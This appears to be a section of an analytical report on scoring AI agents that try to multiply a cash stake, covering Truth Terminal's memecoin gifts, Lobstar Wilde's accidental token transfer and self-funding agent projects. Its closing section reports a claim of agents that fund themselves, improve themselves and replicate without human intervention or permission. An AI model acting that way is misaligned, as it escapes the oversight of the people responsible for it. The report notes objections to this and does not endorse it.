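Even allowing for thin trading, Truth Terminal's wallet was almost certainly worth more than ten times its $50,000 grant in real money. Just before the private sale, its 20 million Fartcoins had a paper value of about $33.6 million. If the pools had held only 2 million Fartcoins in total, selling all 20 million into them would still have brought in about $3 million, or 60 times the grant. The pools would have had to hold fewer than about 300,000 Fartcoins for the sale to bring in less than $500,000, which is ten times the grant.

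A token's quoted value can also create a tax debt. Ayrey's lawyers worried that he would owe tax on the quoted value of his tokens because the law treated them as his property. If the whole $40 million had been taxed at 39%, New Zealand's top income tax rate, he would have owed $15.6 million, even if the tokens later collapsed in price.

### A multiple of 800, or less than two

The first two multiples in this table are raw, and the other two are earned multiples, with the gifts taken out.

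| What counts | Value | Multiple | Share of the required gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at quoted prices, late 2024 | $40 million | 800 | 8,878% |
| Private sale alone, if it brought in $25 million | $25 million | 500 | 5,544% |
| No gifts, bitcoin kept until January 2025 | about $90,000 | 1.8 | 9% |
| No gifts, bitcoin all spent | $0 | 0 | −11.1% |

The third row assumes that Ayrey held the 0.866 bitcoin as bitcoin's price rose above $100,000 by January 2025. He may not have held it. The Daily Dot found that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets, and MDZ reports that the bot paid Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator. Subtracting the cost of computing and Ayrey's time would lower both earned multiples.

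The gap between 500 and 1.8 depends on when the gifts are valued. If a scorer deducts the Fartcoins at the $40,000 they were worth early on, the wallet keeps the credit for their later rise, and the earned multiple is still about 499. If the scorer deducts them at their closing price, nothing is left. Suleyman said nothing about gifts, so this report adds another rule to his test. A scorer deducts a gift at its arrival price if the agent could have sold it, and at its closing price if somebody else decided whether to sell. An agent that chooses to keep shares it receives has made an investment decision. Truth Terminal could not sell, and Ayrey had promised to leave the holdings alone until he had a governance process in place, so its gifts are deducted at their closing price.

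The grant also had almost nothing to do with the gifts. A shop uses its stake to buy stock and then sells it, but the bot did not use its bitcoin to buy any of the tokens that made it rich. If Andreessen had sent $500, the same $40 million would have been 80,000 times the stake. If he had sent nothing, there would be no multiple, as with the AI Village's fundraisers. His money probably helped by making the bot famous, although a smaller sum from him might have done so too.

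CryptoRank's *“Truth Terminal” Turns $50k into $3.9M Trading Solana Memecoins* credits the bot with trading, though it could not trade. Metatrends made a similar leap when it declared that Truth Terminal had passed Suleyman's test.

### Are the gifts really earnings?

There is a reasonable case for counting the tokens as income, because many senders wanted something in return. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, which would make those senders customers. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and donated some of them, hoping the attention would raise their value, as it did for Fartcoin. Human influencers make a living from much the same exchange, and their fees count as income.

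The bot's posts clearly had commercial value. Kelly Ye, a portfolio manager with a financial interest in GOAT, told Unchained that the token did not need paid promoters because the bot promoted it for free. A program that can only write text moved the prices of several tokens, which is close to the influence on the world that Easwaran thought the tenfold test should detect.

But Truth Terminal never sold this service. No sender had an agreement with it, and each could have sent nothing. A charity's fee for a fundraising agent would count as income because the charity agreed to pay it, and the same standard works here. If Truth Terminal had charged $5,000 per endorsement and clearly labelled the posts as advertising, the strict rules would count every dollar. At that price, it would have needed 180 customers to earn $900,000, which does not seem impossible for an account with a quarter of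 a million followers.

It is also hard to know how much of the attention was due to the bot itself. Andreessen's patronage brought it to the attention of wealthy people, and many early fans were interested in Ayrey's project as a whole. Thousands of people have since launched chatbots and tokens, so judging these bots by the one that became famous raises the same selection problem as judging a trading contest by its winner. The AI Village's second fundraiser also suggests that people would give less to a repeat.

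Accepting the argument in full would raise the earned multiple to several hundred, but the run would still fail because Ayrey controlled the money and could block posts, and nobody had announced a test or a closing date.

### Praising a token while holding it

In many countries, buying an asset, praising it in public and selling it after the price rises may be illegal, especially if the seller hides their holding. The European Union's crypto regulation, MiCA, treats this as market manipulation when the person doesn't properly disclose the conflict of interest. Those rules took effect at the end of December 2024, after the bot's first GOAT posts but before the Fartcoin sale. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission staff said in February 2025 that memecoins are generally not securities, so the stricter duties of stock promoters probably don't apply, though the laws against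 fraud still do.

Several facts count in Ayrey's favour. The wallet was public, strangers had created the tokens, and a private sale is less likely to hurt other holders than dumping 15 million tokens on the market. He also said he would not trade on his inside knowledge of the project.

That knowledge was valuable, though, because he could see or block posts that moved prices. He held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth $490,000 in October 2024, and said they were gifts he had not traded. When the bot's side put money from the Fartcoin sale into GOAT, the price of his own tokens rose too. CoinGape reports that he promised to donate them when it was practical.

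None of this shows that Ayrey broke a law. The legal doubt affects the score only if the scorer counts the tokens as earnings, because the strict rules already deduct them as gifts. A scorer who counts them would also have to subtract any profit from unlawful promotion, and nobody can say how much of Fartcoin's price was due to the bot's posts. An agent that announced an attempt to pass by promoting its own tokens would therefore risk the whole result on a legal question that may take years to settle.

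### Lobstar Wilde and the 4 SOL

In February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer who worked at OpenAI, gave Lobstar Wilde, an agent he had created, its own wallet and $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent's job was to turn the money into $1 million. SolanaFloor, a site that covers Solana, reports that Pash announced the experiment on X on 20 February and had told the agent to make no mistakes. It also reports that the agent would document its progress on its own X account.

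The target means a gain of $950,000, which is slightly harder than the strict rules require. Pash also met part of the announcement condition by publishing the stake and the goal at the start, but he apparently set no closing date.

Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR. They gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed the token's trading fees to its wallet, according to ForkLog. On 22 February an X user claimed that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $300) for treatment. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52.4 million.

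ForkLog and DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* put the value of the lost tokens at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788. The sources most likely used prices from different times, since the number of tokens is the same. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000 and that the price later rose 32%.

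If the agent had kept the tokens and all its SOL, its wallet would have been worth between $300,000 and $491,788 on paper, a multiple of 6.0 to 9.8. The gift of tokens would have made the agent look close to passing the tenfold test two days after the start.

Mistakenly giving away its tokens barely affects Lobstar Wilde's earned multiple. The agent could sell the tokens, so the scorer deducts them at their arrival price, which is usually tiny for a newly created memecoin. The earned multiple would therefore be close to 1 on 22 February, unless the agent had already made or lost money with its SOL. The strict rules shouldn't reward the agent for receiving the tokens, so they shouldn't punish it for losing the rise in their price, even if that looks lenient for an agent that had just given away several times its stake.

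The mistake is strong evidence of the risk to the stake. DEXTools traces it to a problem with the agent's session, the running record that its harness keeps, while Whale Alert suspects an error with decimals or the interface. Either fault could have emptied the rest of the wallet. A limit on each payment would probably have prevented the transfer, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine had an $80 order limit for the same purpose. Under the strict rules, Pash could have included such a limit in the harness before the start, but adding one on 23 February would have been an intervention.

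The trading fees are harder to classify than the tokens. Traders pay them repeatedly, and the agent's posts help attract those traders, so the fees look more like income than the 5% gift does. But strangers chose where the fees would go, and the agent provides nothing in return. Even if a scorer counts them, earning $950,000 would take $190 million in trades, assuming the wallet receives 0.5% of each trade.

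These fees also give the agent an unusual incentive. News of the mistake spread quickly and the token's price then rose, so the wallet may have earned more in fees because of it. There is no sign that Pash staged the mistake, but a scorer should be wary of any experiment in which a public disaster is profitable. The fees raise the same legal doubt as Ayrey's GOAT, because the agent makes money whenever its posts lead people to trade.

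### Agents that claim to pay their own way

Also in February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that funds its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* describes his system, Conway Terminal, which lets agents act online without human permission. The agents pay through x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets software make payments.

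Wen's claim is about survival, a much lower bar than growing tenfold. An agent that earns just enough to cover its computing costs breaks even, though that would still beat all 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench. Conway's agents can't be properly scored unless Wen publishes a starting stake, a closing balance and the source of the income, because an agent can also pay its bills with donated tokens.

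Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that putting more distance between people and AI systems is bad for the world. He also disputed that such agents are sovereign, since they run on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This dependence affects the score. A self-funding agent that barely breaks even would start losing money if its model supplier raised prices, and would stop working if the supplier cut off access, however much its wallet held.
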